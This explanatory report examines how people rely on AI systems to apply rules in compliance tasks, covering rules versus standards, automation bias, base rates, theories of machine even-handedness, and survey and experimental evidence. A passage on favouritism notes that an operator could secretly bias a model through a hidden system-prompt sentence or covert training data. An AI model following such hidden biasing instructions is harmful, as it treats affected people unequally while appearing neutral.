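# Human reliance on AI systems for rule-following and compliance tasks

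## What it means to rely on a machine to apply a rule

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide, or help decide, whether somebody has kept to a rule. Banks use software to check payments for signs of money laundering. Similar systems check posts on online platforms, returns at tax offices, and close line calls at tennis tournaments. The systems range from statistical models that give each case a risk score to large language models, which take a rule and a case as ordinary text and produce an answer. A *compliance task* is work that checks or enforces adherence to rules, and people *rely* on a system when they let its output shape what they do in such a task.

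People rely on machines to apply rules partly because they expect a machine to apply a rule the same way every time and without favour. Whether it does, and how people behave when they assume it does, are empirical questions. Much of the confusion about them arises because different fields use the same few words in different ways.

### Making a rule and applying it

*Rule application* means deciding whether a case falls under a rule that somebody else has already made. A town council makes a rule when it sets a speed limit of 50 km/h, and a police officer applies it by comparing a car's speed with the limit. Either can go wrong without the other. For example, a speed camera that measures perfectly will still catch a driver who is rushing a passenger to hospital. If the fine seems unjust, the fault lies in the limit or in the lack of an exception to it.

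Legal scholars contrast precise rules with *standards*, which state a principle and leave the details to whoever judges the case. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates the difference with driving laws. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, and only the driver's speed matters. A law against driving faster than is reasonable is a standard, and the judge has to look into the driving conditions and weigh them. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing: lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. The distinction doesn't depend on how complicated the law is. A tax code with four hundred exceptions can still consist of rules, provided that lawmakers wrote the exceptions in advance.

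A precise rule always fits some cases badly. A 50 km/h limit forbids 55 on an empty road at dawn and permits 48 in thick fog. A standard can deal sensibly with both drivers, but neither can know beforehand exactly what it permits, and two judges may draw the line in different places. Rules take effort to write but little effort to apply, so Korobkin expects them to be worth the effort where identical disputes come up often. Compliance tasks meet that condition because they involve thousands of near-identical cases.

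Korobkin treats rules and standards as the ends of a spectrum, and laws can move along it. If courts excuse speeding drivers often enough, the speed limit comes to resemble a standard. A standard can also become more like a rule. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and one court finds that a flat without heating fails the test. Once later courts treat that decision as settling every case about an unheated flat, the standard contains a rule. Something similar can happen when a machine applies a standard. If a system sorts a million car journeys into careful and careless, and always draws the line in the same place, drivers in effect face a rule that no legislature wrote.

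Conventional software could hardly apply a standard such as "drive with care." The law-review article *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* argued that program code strips out the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language, and predicted that most efforts to rewrite legal rules as code would fail. Language models have weakened that objection, since a user can give one the standard as written and get an answer. But the standard still doesn't specify what counts as careful driving, so that has to come from the model's training, the operator's instructions, or a person who reviews the result.

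### Five roles for a system

How much judgement people hand over depends on the job they give the system. An *adviser* offers an opinion on a case that a person is handling, as when an employee asks a chatbot whether a client's gift breaks company policy and then decides for herself. A *monitor* checks every case and flags some for people, who make the final decision on those but may never look at the rest. A *reviewer* checks a decision that a person has already made, as in a replay of an umpire's call. An *enforcer* acts without waiting for anyone's approval, for example by stopping a payment or removing a post.

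The remaining role is *source of the rule*. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett predict a form of law they call the micro-directive. Lawmakers would enact a broad goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands covering every possible scenario. Casey and Niblett expect this to combine the benefits of rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. It would also end the separation between making a rule and applying it. A driver contesting a command could compare it only with the broad goal, because no person would have written a precise rule beforehand.

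People keep some role in most of these arrangements, but the role varies. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three layers of human oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or halts individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people such as developers monitor performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces the legal and contractual duties attached to the system's use. One person can work in more than one layer. For example, a radiologist may override a diagnostic tool for one patient and also report a pattern of errors to its developers. When a system acts as enforcer, there may be no real-time oversight, and a mistake then reaches the person affected before any overseer sees it. Gaube and colleagues also warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without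 giving them the power to do so.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do what it should. *Reliance* is behaviour that depends on the system's output, whether or not the person trusts it. *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, places trust between a person's beliefs about a machine and their intention to use it, but circumstances can still keep the person from acting on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on.

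Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe mismatches between trust and reliance in both directions. Some people report trusting an AI system but do not use it. In a cross-cultural study they cite, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. A survey that finds low trust in AI is therefore weak evidence of low reliance. However, some sources combine the two terms. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, defines reliance as how much a person trusts, and potentially acts on, a model's output.

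Both trust and reliance can be excessive or insufficient. Lee and See use *calibration* to mean the match between a person's trust and the machine's real capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines the corresponding behaviours. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also count delegating a decision the user should have kept as overreliance.

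From here on, *overreliance* means depending on an output when the available evidence should have led the person to reject or check it, and *underreliance* means setting aside an output that the evidence supported. Judging people by the evidence they had is fairer than judging them by whether the advice was right. Scoring by correctness works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answers, but it is harsh on an inspector who accepted a wrong output that nobody in her position could have recognised as wrong. A high score also doesn't show that someone relied on the system appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that a user who accepts everything from an accurate system may perform well without ever distinguishing good advice from bad.

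Underreliance gets less attention, but it also causes errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, people missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them. When they started with a correct answer, they switched to a wrong one from the AI 1.7% of the time. The two percentages have different denominators, and answering questions differs from inspecting accounts, so the comparison is only suggestive for compliance work.

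*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary information. In *Automation*, a report to NASA that includes experiments on simulated flight tasks, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a *commission error* when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. Older work often calls all of this *misuse*, Parasuraman and Riley's term for overreliance on automation. The opposite, underreliance, is called *disuse*.

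Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, object to the word "over-reliance", arguing that it suggests a complacent operator and so makes training look like the natural cure. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, where the harmful effects could occur even among readers who reported mistrusting the tool. A reader can miss a tumour without deferring to the software at all, because examining false prompts leaves less time to search the rest of the image. An organisation that counts omissions therefore needs separate evidence to explain them.

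Research on alarms uses "compliance" and "reliance" differently from this report. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* suggested distinguishing them as two dimensions of trust in a warning system, and Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In that usage, a pilot who climbs because a collision warning sounds is showing compliance, and a pilot who flies straight on because no warning sounds is showing reliance. According to Alberdi and colleagues, undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance leads to omission errors. Below, compliance means adherence to rules, never a response to an alarm, and reliance covers both acting on a flag and staying passive without one.

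### Ten thousand transactions

Suppose a bank must check 10,000 transactions against a rule, and 100 of them (1%) break it. The AI tool it uses as a monitor catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant transactions.

| | In breach | Not in breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, about 15%. Many people expect a figure nearer 90%, because they confuse the share of breaches that the tool flags with the share of flags that are breaches. The gap comes from the *base rate*, the proportion of all cases that really are in breach. Innocent transactions outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the innocent produces more flags than a high success rate among the guilty. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *h* and false-flag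 rate *f*,

share of flags that are right = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If 10% of transactions were in breach, the same tool's flags would be right two times in three. If only 0.1% were, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. A vendor's test on a sample in which half the transactions are breaches is therefore a poor guide to how often the flags will be right in an office where breaches are rare. Overall accuracy is not much help either, because the tool classifies about 95% of transactions correctly, while a tool that never flagged anything would score 99% if 1% of transactions were in breach.

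If a human reviewer confirms every flag, she makes 495 commission errors and her review changes no outcomes. Only 15% of the flags are right, which gives her ample reason to check them, so this is overreliance by any definition.

A colleague checks only the flagged transactions but makes no mistakes on them. He clears the 495 innocent ones and confirms the 90 breaches, but never sees the other 10 breaches, which become omission errors. These errors alone do not prove that he is overreliant, because that also depends on how much harm a missed breach does and how much work checking takes. To find the 10, he would have to read 9,415 unflagged transactions, roughly 940 for every breach. Skipping that work is sensible if the breaches are late expense claims, but the bank should at least sample the unflagged transactions if the breaches are payments to a terrorist group.

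A third reviewer, worn out by false flags, dismisses them all. He is right about 85% of the flags but lets all 100 breaches through. These cases also show that a manager can tell little about a reviewer from the agreement rate alone. A perfect reviewer would reject most of this tool's flags, and a manager would be wrong to take that for stubbornness.

### Moving the line and telling cases apart

Many such tools give each transaction a score and flag those above a chosen cut-off, the *decision threshold*. Lowering it catches more breaches and troubles more innocent customers. Raising it does the reverse. A separate matter is *discrimination*, how well the scores tell breaches from innocent transactions in the first place. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to people monitoring AI systems, keeps the two apart. If the scores of guilty and innocent transactions each follow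 a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the curves is

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-flag rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. For the bank's tool *d′* is about 2.9. The threshold can move without changing that number:

| Threshold | Breaches caught | Breaches missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% |
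| Original | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Lower | 97 | 3 | about 1,460 | 6% |

A tool with better discrimination might catch the same 90 breaches with only 99 false flags, which no setting of the original tool can do. When a supplier announces that an update catches more breaches, the buyer needs to know how the number of false flags changed, because lowering the threshold would also catch more breaches. Choosing the threshold is part of making the rules, even when a technician does it, because it determines how many innocent people are bothered for each breach found.

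*Consistency* means giving like cases the same answer, and accuracy means giving the right one. If the bank runs its 10,000 transactions through the tool again and gets the same 585 flags, the tool is perfectly consistent but still wrong about 505 transactions. Its errors may also have a pattern. If the 10 misses are all payments split to stay under a reporting limit, anyone who learns the trick can repeat it every month, while the same innocent customers keep being flagged.

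Another tool could have the same error rates but make its mistakes at random on each run. It would treat people less evenly, because two identical payments could get different answers. But running it again would expose many of its mistakes, while running the first tool again would expose none. On average, both runs of the second tool would miss only one of the hundred breaches.

If two answers to the same case differ under a precise rule, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because both answers could be wrong. Under a standard such as "drive with care", competent judges may disagree about a borderline case, and there may be no set of correct answers to test against. A tester can still measure consistency easily, but can measure accuracy only by choosing whose judgement to treat as correct.

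## Theories of why people expect machines to apply rules evenly

Most people form expectations about a machine's consistency without seeing it tested. Psychologists, legal scholars and historians have suggested at least seven reasons why people so often expect machines to apply rules more evenly than humans do. To compare these explanations, suppose a city uses photographs and fridge temperature logs to decide which restaurants have broken its hygiene rules, and residents expect software to do this more evenly than a human inspector.

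### Beliefs about machines

The residents may be using a mental shortcut that communication researchers call the *machine heuristic*. They would then be assuming that the software is accurate and unbiased because it is a machine, without examining this particular one. Sundar, who developed the idea, tested a version of it with a co-author in an experiment in which 160 people made airline reservations. Participants were more likely to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Those who believed more strongly that machines are trustworthy disclosed more to the machine but not to the human, so they weren't just more trusting in general. But keeping a card number safe differs from applying a rule. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which used three surveys to build a questionnaire measuring the belief, found that people's labels for machines include "fair" and "expert" but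 also "rigid". A resident could therefore expect software to apply rules evenly because it seems rigid, without thinking well of it.

The *mind perception* explanation is based on what people think a machine lacks. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of various characters, including a robot. Participants credited the robot with some capacity to plan and act but hardly any to feel. If residents see the software the same way, they will assume it cannot pity an owner who cries or resent one who is rude.

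Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, emphasize AI's lack of self-interest instead. People habitually look for the motives behind a decision, and an official who enforces rules can have bad ones. She might take a bribe or protect a cousin's café. Software has no desire for money or status and could not enjoy the proceeds of cheating. Lacking self-interest is different from lacking feelings, since an inspector with nothing to gain may still feel sorry for an owner, and an unsympathetic one may still take a bribe. Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments, which the next section describes, support the idea that people attribute fewer ulterior motives to an AI.

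Castelo and colleagues studied whether people think a machine's abilities fit the task. They found that people were about as willing to take financial advice from a computer as from a person, but greatly preferred a person's advice about dating, which they saw as more subjective. Nyilasy and colleagues extend this to compliance, arguing that people see checking large amounts of information against settled rules as suited to a machine, even if they would never let a machine settle a moral dilemma.

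### Beliefs about procedures and people

Some explanations are mainly about what people want from any procedure, rather than about machines. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure fair when it treats everyone consistently, suppresses bias, uses accurate information, allows for correction, represents those it affects and meets ethical standards. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on interviews with Chicago residents about the police and courts, found that people cared about the fairness of the process as well as whether they won. Software should seem fair because it appears consistent and neutral, but it may do badly on correction and representation if nobody listens to the people it affects. Tyler's respondents also cared more about an official's honesty and effort to be fair than about getting the same outcome as other people. Few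 of them would describe software as making an effort, so his findings don't easily explain a preference for machines.

Historians have found evidence of a similar preference from long before AI. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to calculation and fixed procedures when outsiders distrust their judgement. His examples include American army engineers, who formalised their cost-benefit analysis under pressure from powerful opponents. In *Objectivity* (2007), Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe nineteenth-century scientists who feared that an artist's judgement would distort their images. These scientists wanted as little human intervention as possible, even if the images were less clear. On this view, the city's software appeals to people because it leaves nobody any discretion, and a printed points table might appeal to them just as much.

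The remaining theory is that people expect machines to avoid *noise*, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define in their 2021 book *Noise* as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Two honest inspectors may disagree about one kitchen, so a resident could prefer software without suspecting anybody of favouritism. Noise may be a good reason to want a machine, but it is doubtful that it explains what the public expects. At one insurance company the book describes, executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same case to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. If professionals misjudge the noise in their own firm by that much, residents are unlikely to have noticed it among hygiene inspectors.

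### Telling the accounts apart

All seven accounts predict that residents will expect more evenness from the software. Their predictions differ once a detail of the case changes.

| Account | Change to the case | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Machine heuristic | Hide the signs that a machine is deciding | The software loses its advantage, mostly among people who hold the belief strongly |
| Mind perception | Make the software seem to have feelings | Residents expect it to play favourites, though it has nothing to gain |
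| Absence of self-interest | Give the inspector no possible stake in the result | The inspector catches up, though she still has feelings |
| Task fit | Replace "fridges below 5°C" with "a welcoming kitchen" | The software loses its advantage, though nobody's motives have changed |
| Procedural justice | Let owners put their case to the inspector but not to the software | The inspector gains, even if the verdicts stay the same |
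| Trust in mechanical procedure | Replace the software with a printed points table | The table does as well as the software |
| Awareness of noise | Show that different inspectors reach the same verdicts | The inspector catches up, even among residents who suspect her of bias |

No single study has run all seven comparisons, but *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) provides a useful test. In one experiment, 707 participants read about a taxi that had either run over a woman or rushed an injured woman to hospital. The evidence that the taxi belonged to a particular company was either witness testimony or the company's share of local taxis. Participants then predicted whether a human judge and a computer judge would punish or reward the company.

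Participants expected the computer judge to be readier to act on the evidence, by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale for punishment and 0.50 for reward. The story gave neither judge anything to gain, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. A belief that computers lack mercy might explain the extra severity, but not why participants also expected more rewards from the computer.

Participants also expected the human judge to give more weight to a witness than to a statistic about taxis, and expected the computer to treat the two alike. This result is fragile, since four earlier experiments by English and colleagues had not found it, and a sixth suggested that the cartoon pictures in those studies had suppressed it. If it holds, people expect a machine to treat like cases alike partly because they expect it to miss differences that a person would notice.

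Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people liked humanlike AI agents better but followed robotic ones more. In a trivia task, the more humanlike participants rated an agent, the less often they changed their answers to match it. The university attributes this to people seeing machines as more objective. Mind perception would predict the same result, so the experiment does not distinguish it from the machine heuristic. In a driving simulation, however, participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

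### From "no motives" to "the right answer"

Whichever account is right, people who rely on a machine to apply a rule often reason in four steps, each of which can be wrong: the machine has no motives, so it has no favourites, so it applies the rule evenly, so it applies the rule correctly.

Even if software has no use for money, its owner can profit from having it apply rules unevenly. A food delivery platform that polices its own restaurants could set its software to enforce its rules less strictly against those that bring in the most commission. In the law-review article *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a country whose only judge is a language model. He accepts that whoever built and maintained such a judge might hold dangerous power, but argues that language models are very hard to rig. He cites a federal judge who thought it almost inconceivable that anyone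 could secretly add enough text to a model's training data to change its answers. He also suggests new checks and balances for the technicians.

The checks would be needed because an operator can change a model's answers without changing its training data. Coan and Surden explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* that nearly all language models receive a *system prompt*, instructions placed before the user's question and hidden from the user. An operator could add one sentence there telling the model to give large restaurants the benefit of the doubt.

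Favouritism doesn't require a motive either. Suppose the city trains its software on twenty years of inspectors' decisions, and the inspectors were harsher on restaurants owned by immigrants. If an owner's name or district helps to predict those decisions, the software can learn to repeat the pattern without anyone at the city wanting it to. Coan and Surden note that some models also store facts about a user and draw on them later, so a judge who prefers one school of interpretation may get answers that suit her without asking for them.

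A system that favours no one can still apply rules unevenly. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can occasionally get a different answer. Suppliers also replace their models. Coan and Surden counted at least five versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in less than two years, all under the same name. If a city used a model to assess kitchens and the supplier updated it in June, two identical kitchens might get different verdicts in May and July.

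Finally, an even-handed system can repeat the same mistake, as the bank's tool did. If the rule requires all fridges to stay below 5°C and its drafters forgot about wine, the software will fine every wine bar in the city. If the city's thermometers read two degrees too high, it will also fine kitchens that comply. An inspector who opens the fridge may notice either mistake. Kieffaber doubts that even his ideal machine judge could reliably tell whether a witness is lying, and would have a jury establish the facts and enter them into the machine.

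These failures don't show that an inspector would do better, and in the immigrant example the software learned its bias from inspectors. Coan and Surden rightly insist on comparing the machine with the people who would otherwise do the job. But their errors are likely to follow different patterns. An inspector's mistakes may be scattered across the city, where nobody connects them. The wine-fridge mistake affects every wine bar in the same month, which does more damage, but it is easier to spot and one amendment can correct it.

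### Whether even application is worth wanting

When software has the right facts, there is a good case for wanting it to apply rules evenly, because discretion tends to help people who know how to ask for it. Kieffaber gives the example of Dioguardi, an American litigant who spoke broken English and could not afford a lawyer. A court dismissed his complaint as incomprehensible, and although an appeal court reversed the dismissal, Kieffaber doubts that he fared well afterwards. Software that treated his complaint the same way regardless of his grammar would have served him better.

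Kieffaber addresses his main argument to *textualists*, lawyers who believe that judges should follow the words of a statute rather than its purpose or results. He argues that of the reasons they give, which include democracy and the legitimacy of the courts, only predictability holds up. Human judges make the law unpredictable through bias, error, and disagreement about questions the text leaves open. He therefore imagines a new country in 2030 where people write the laws and one model, Judge.AI, applies them. Any citizen can describe a planned action to Judge.AI and learn whether it is legal, and the answer is binding if the citizen goes ahead. Kieffaber concludes that anyone who values predictability above all must call this a utopia. He doesn't claim it would be good, and he admits that Judge.AI would enforce a Holocaust if the legislature enacted one.

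Kieffaber's conclusion follows largely because he stipulates that Judge.AI is neutral and that it works. The machine's intelligence contributes surprisingly little. Kieffaber says it could flip a coin where the text gives no answer, provided it announced the result before the citizen acted and never reversed it. So the predictability comes from the binding promise. Human officials can make such promises too, and some tax authorities already give binding rulings in advance, though a machine could do it for everyone at little cost.

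Predictability is also different from evenness. If Judge.AI flipped a separate coin for each citizen, two people planning the same thing could get opposite answers, even though each would know how their own case would be decided. Kieffaber assumes elsewhere that the machine would rule the same way in similar cases, but the promise alone doesn't require it.

The obvious objection to applying rules evenly is that it leaves no room for mercy. Kieffaber gives the example of Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, who gets five years in prison for stealing bread to feed his family. He replies that the hope of mercy may have encouraged the theft, and that a judge known to be merciless would probably have deterred it. This reply is weak because, by Kieffaber's own account, Valjean stole mainly because his family would otherwise starve. Kieffaber responds better to the worry that exact knowledge of the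 law would help villains stay just inside it, arguing that their success would reveal loopholes the legislature could close. He concedes that people would suffer in the meantime.

People make sound exceptions without a complete account of right and wrong. An inspector can see that a rule about fridges wasn't meant for wine, and the legislators who wrote the rule had no complete moral theory either. This counts against his final argument, which is that anyone who wants exceptions needs such an account and nobody has one.

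The same person may want an inspector to ignore individual circumstances and a doctor to consider them. English and colleagues cite research by Longoni and colleagues in which people rated computerised medical practitioners as less able than human ones to recognise what was unique about their condition.

Coan and Surden object, on different grounds, that a machine cannot take the judgement out of interpretation. Under their proposed "law of conservation of judgment", value choices that judges remove from one stage of a decision reappear at another. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), they tested two language models on the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the quartering of soldiers in a house in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked whether it also stops a state governor from moving into somebody's home. ChatGPT's answer was no, because a governor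 isn't a soldier, while Claude's was yes, because the amendment protects homes from the government. Lawyers could defend either reading, so a judge who picked one of the models would also have picked a theory of interpretation, perhaps without knowing it.

The wording of the prompt also affects the answers. Coan and Surden gave both models the questions from two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action, with four different instructions about how to interpret the Constitution. The models agreed with each other every time, but their answers changed with the instructions. When told briefly to follow the Constitution's original public meaning, both allowed states to ban abortion before a foetus is viable. When given a longer description of the same approach, which stressed how often that meaning is unclear, both ruled such bans unconstitutional. Both models also reversed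 every answer when given standard counterarguments. Coan and Surden call this an illustration rather than a robust experiment, and the models date from 2024. Better models might resist the counterarguments, but somebody would still have to choose which description to put in the prompt.

This objection is much weaker for precise rules. Coan and Surden say the law leaves little to decide about age limits and filing deadlines, and many compliance tasks are similar. Moving a judgement can also be an improvement. A value choice is less open to favouritism when a legislature makes it once, in public, before knowing who will be affected, than when an inspector makes it repeatedly while facing the owner. Kieffaber wants the legislature to make all such choices, but Coan and Surden's results show why whoever writes the prompt would end up making some of them. In the city's case, most of the judgement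 behind the fridge rule went into choosing 5°C, a limit anyone can read and contest. With a standard such as "keep a hygienic kitchen", much of the judgement could be made in a prompt that restaurant owners never see.

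## Surveys and scenario experiments on AI as an enforcer of rules

Pollsters and psychologists have both studied whether people expect machines to apply rules evenly. In polls, many people expect AI to treat everyone alike, but most don't want it to have the final say. Psychologists' *scenario experiments* help explain how people can hold both views. Participants in these experiments judge a described situation in which the researchers randomly vary one feature, such as whether the official is a person or an AI.

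### Polls about even treatment

Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) contains the most direct poll result. Pew asked Americans whether AI would do better or worse than humans at treating all job applicants the same way. Some 47% said better, 15% said worse, 14% said about the same, and most of the rest were unsure. Pew surveyed 11,004 people in December 2022, according to TechRepublic.

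Respondents credited AI with being more even-handed, but not with being better at every part of hiring. Only 27% expected it to do better at identifying well-qualified applicants, and 23% expected it to do worse. On seeing potential in people who don't quite fit the job description, 44% expected it to do worse and 17% better. Few can have based their belief in AI's even-handedness on experience, since 61% had heard nothing at all about employers using AI in hiring.

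Expecting AI to treat applicants evenly did not lead most people to support its use in hiring. Respondents opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision by 71% to 7%, and opposed letting it review applications by 41% to 28%. Two-thirds said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. The most common reason, given by 44% of this group, was that AI would miss the human side of an applicant. One man in his forties complained that to AI he was "just a series of keywords". Among the 32% who would apply, 28% gave fairness or lack of bias as their main reason, or about one in eleven of all adults surveyed.

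Distrust of human recruiters cannot fully explain why people expect AI to be even-handed. Black adults were the group most likely to call racial bias in hiring a major problem (64%, compared with 30% of white adults), yet they were less likely than white adults to think AI would treat applicants more similarly. People who expect a company's recruiters to be biased may expect the same of its software. Still, among Black respondents who saw racial bias as a problem, 47% thought that using AI more would reduce the problem, while about 20% thought it would make it worse.

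More recent polls are less favourable to AI. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US citizens in the spring, 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 56% trusted it not much or not at all. Only 12% thought AI was better than professionals at choosing job candidates, while 50% thought it was worse. Pew Research Center (2026) found that general concern had also grown, with 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But the polls also asked different questions. A filter that rejects every applicant without a degree treats all applicants the same way, yet a critic could still call it biased or bad at choosing staff. The difference between 47% and 32% therefore doesn't show that Americans have lost faith in AI's consistency.

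YouGov's poll also allows a rough comparison between making rules and applying them. For writing legislation, 12% of respondents rated AI better than professionals and 47% rated it worse. For judging court cases, the figures were 10% and 57%. This suggests that people don't always prefer AI that applies rules to AI that makes them. However, judging a case often means interpreting a vague standard, weighing testimony and choosing a sentence, and respondents may have been thinking of those tasks rather than checking a fact against a precise rule.

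People are also doubtful about AI in government. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), which draws on a 2025 survey across member countries, found that 35% of people were confident that government agencies would ensure fair and unbiased treatment when using AI. More were confident that it would lead to better tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%). People who trusted public institutions also tended to be more optimistic about government use of AI, which suggests that respondents were judging the agencies as well as the software.

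### Unchecked use at work

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Although 54% of respondents were wary of trusting AI, 66% of the employees who used it at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it.

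Those two headline figures include employees who had done these things only rarely. The 66% consists of 24% who had rarely relied on AI output without evaluating it and 42% who had done so sometimes or more often. Similarly, 25% had made mistakes because of AI, but only rarely, and 31% had made them sometimes or more often. The survey also covered work in general, and most of these employees were using general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. The 66% would include an employee who didn't check an AI's draft of a party invitation as well as one who didn't check its reading of a tax rule, though only the second is likely to be a case of overreliance.

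Among employees with some AI training, 63% reported complacent or inappropriate use of AI, against 46% of those without training. Gillespie and colleagues found that the difference remained after controlling for how often people used AI. Yet trained employees were also more likely to say that they regularly evaluated AI output and thought about its limits (53% against 40%). They may check the outputs they consider risky and accept the rest without checking, or they may just be better at recognising and admitting careless use. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations.

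Respondents also chose how managers and AI should share decisions such as hiring, promotion and pay. The most popular split, chosen by 45%, was 75% human and 25% AI. Another 29% wanted an even split, 14% wanted no AI at all, and the remaining 12% would give AI most or all of the decision. These preferences are hard to reconcile with how people report using AI. If a manager forwards an AI's ranking of candidates without evaluating it, the human share of the decision is close to zero, regardless of company policy.

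A US survey found a similar contrast between use and approval. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. The same people were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them.

### How a comparison with humans changes the answer

Opinions about AI's fairness also depend on what people have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes an experiment by the political scientist Florian Stoeckel and three co-authors with about 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants were asked how likely they would be to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI made the hiring decision, and how likely if human recruiters did. The researchers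 randomly varied the order of the two questions.

The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who first thought about human recruiters were less worried about discrimination by AI than people who answered the AI question first. They had learned nothing new about the AI. People who considered AI first became more worried about discrimination by humans. Both shifts make AI look better relative to human recruiters.

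The university reports the direction of these shifts but not their size, so they cannot be used to correct other polls. They may partly explain Pew's favourable result, since Pew asked respondents to compare AI with humans, while YouGov's question about unbiased decisions did not mention humans. But YouGov's question about choosing job candidates also asked for a comparison, and AI did badly on it. Comparison probably helps AI more when it draws attention to human bias than when it draws attention to human judgement.

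Stoeckel points out that the shift can happen even if the AI system is biased. An agency could therefore try to make its software acceptable by emphasizing the failings of its own staff, without showing that the software was fair.

### Five experiments on an AI that upholds ethical rules

Nyilasy and colleagues directly tested whether people prefer an AI to a human as an enforcer of moral rules, a job they call *moral compliance*. In their first four experiments, participants read about a company that had put one agent in charge of keeping it to ethical standards, for example in its factories. Some read that the agent was an AI system, and others that it was one of the company's executives. Both agents had completed ethical training and had identical task descriptions. In every story, the company stood to make more money if the agent was lax.

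Participants then rated the company on a seven-point scale. In three of the four studies, the rating was *purchase intention*, or how willing they were to buy its products. The table shows the average ratings and *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A *d* of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Study | Participants | Company | AI agent | Human agent | *d* |
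|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259 adults | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 396 students | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 | 0.42 |
| 2 | (same study) | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 299 adults | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 601 adults | Shoes, nothing known against the agent | 4.85 | 4.53 | 0.21 |
| 4 | (same study) | Shoes, agent with a bad record | 3.49 | 3.19 | 0.22 |

The AI was rated higher every time, though usually only slightly. A *d* of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen participant who had read about the AI would give a higher rating than one who had read about the executive about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Study 1 would be weak evidence by itself, because the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = .037) after the researchers dropped 41 of the 300 people they recruited for spending less than ten seconds on an introductory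 article.

Study 2 also found an advantage for the AI, which makes a fluke unlikely. Its participants were students at an Australian university, who read about companies selling either milk or T-shirts. The researchers chose T-shirts because shoppers have heard about sweatshops, while few people worry about labour conditions when they buy milk. The AI's advantage was about the same for both products, so it doesn't seem to depend on a well-known scandal. The students seem to have read less attentively than the participants in Study 1. Judging by the reported check, roughly a quarter of them misidentified the agent. Such mistakes would normally shrink a difference between the groups, so the true effect may be larger than the one in the table.

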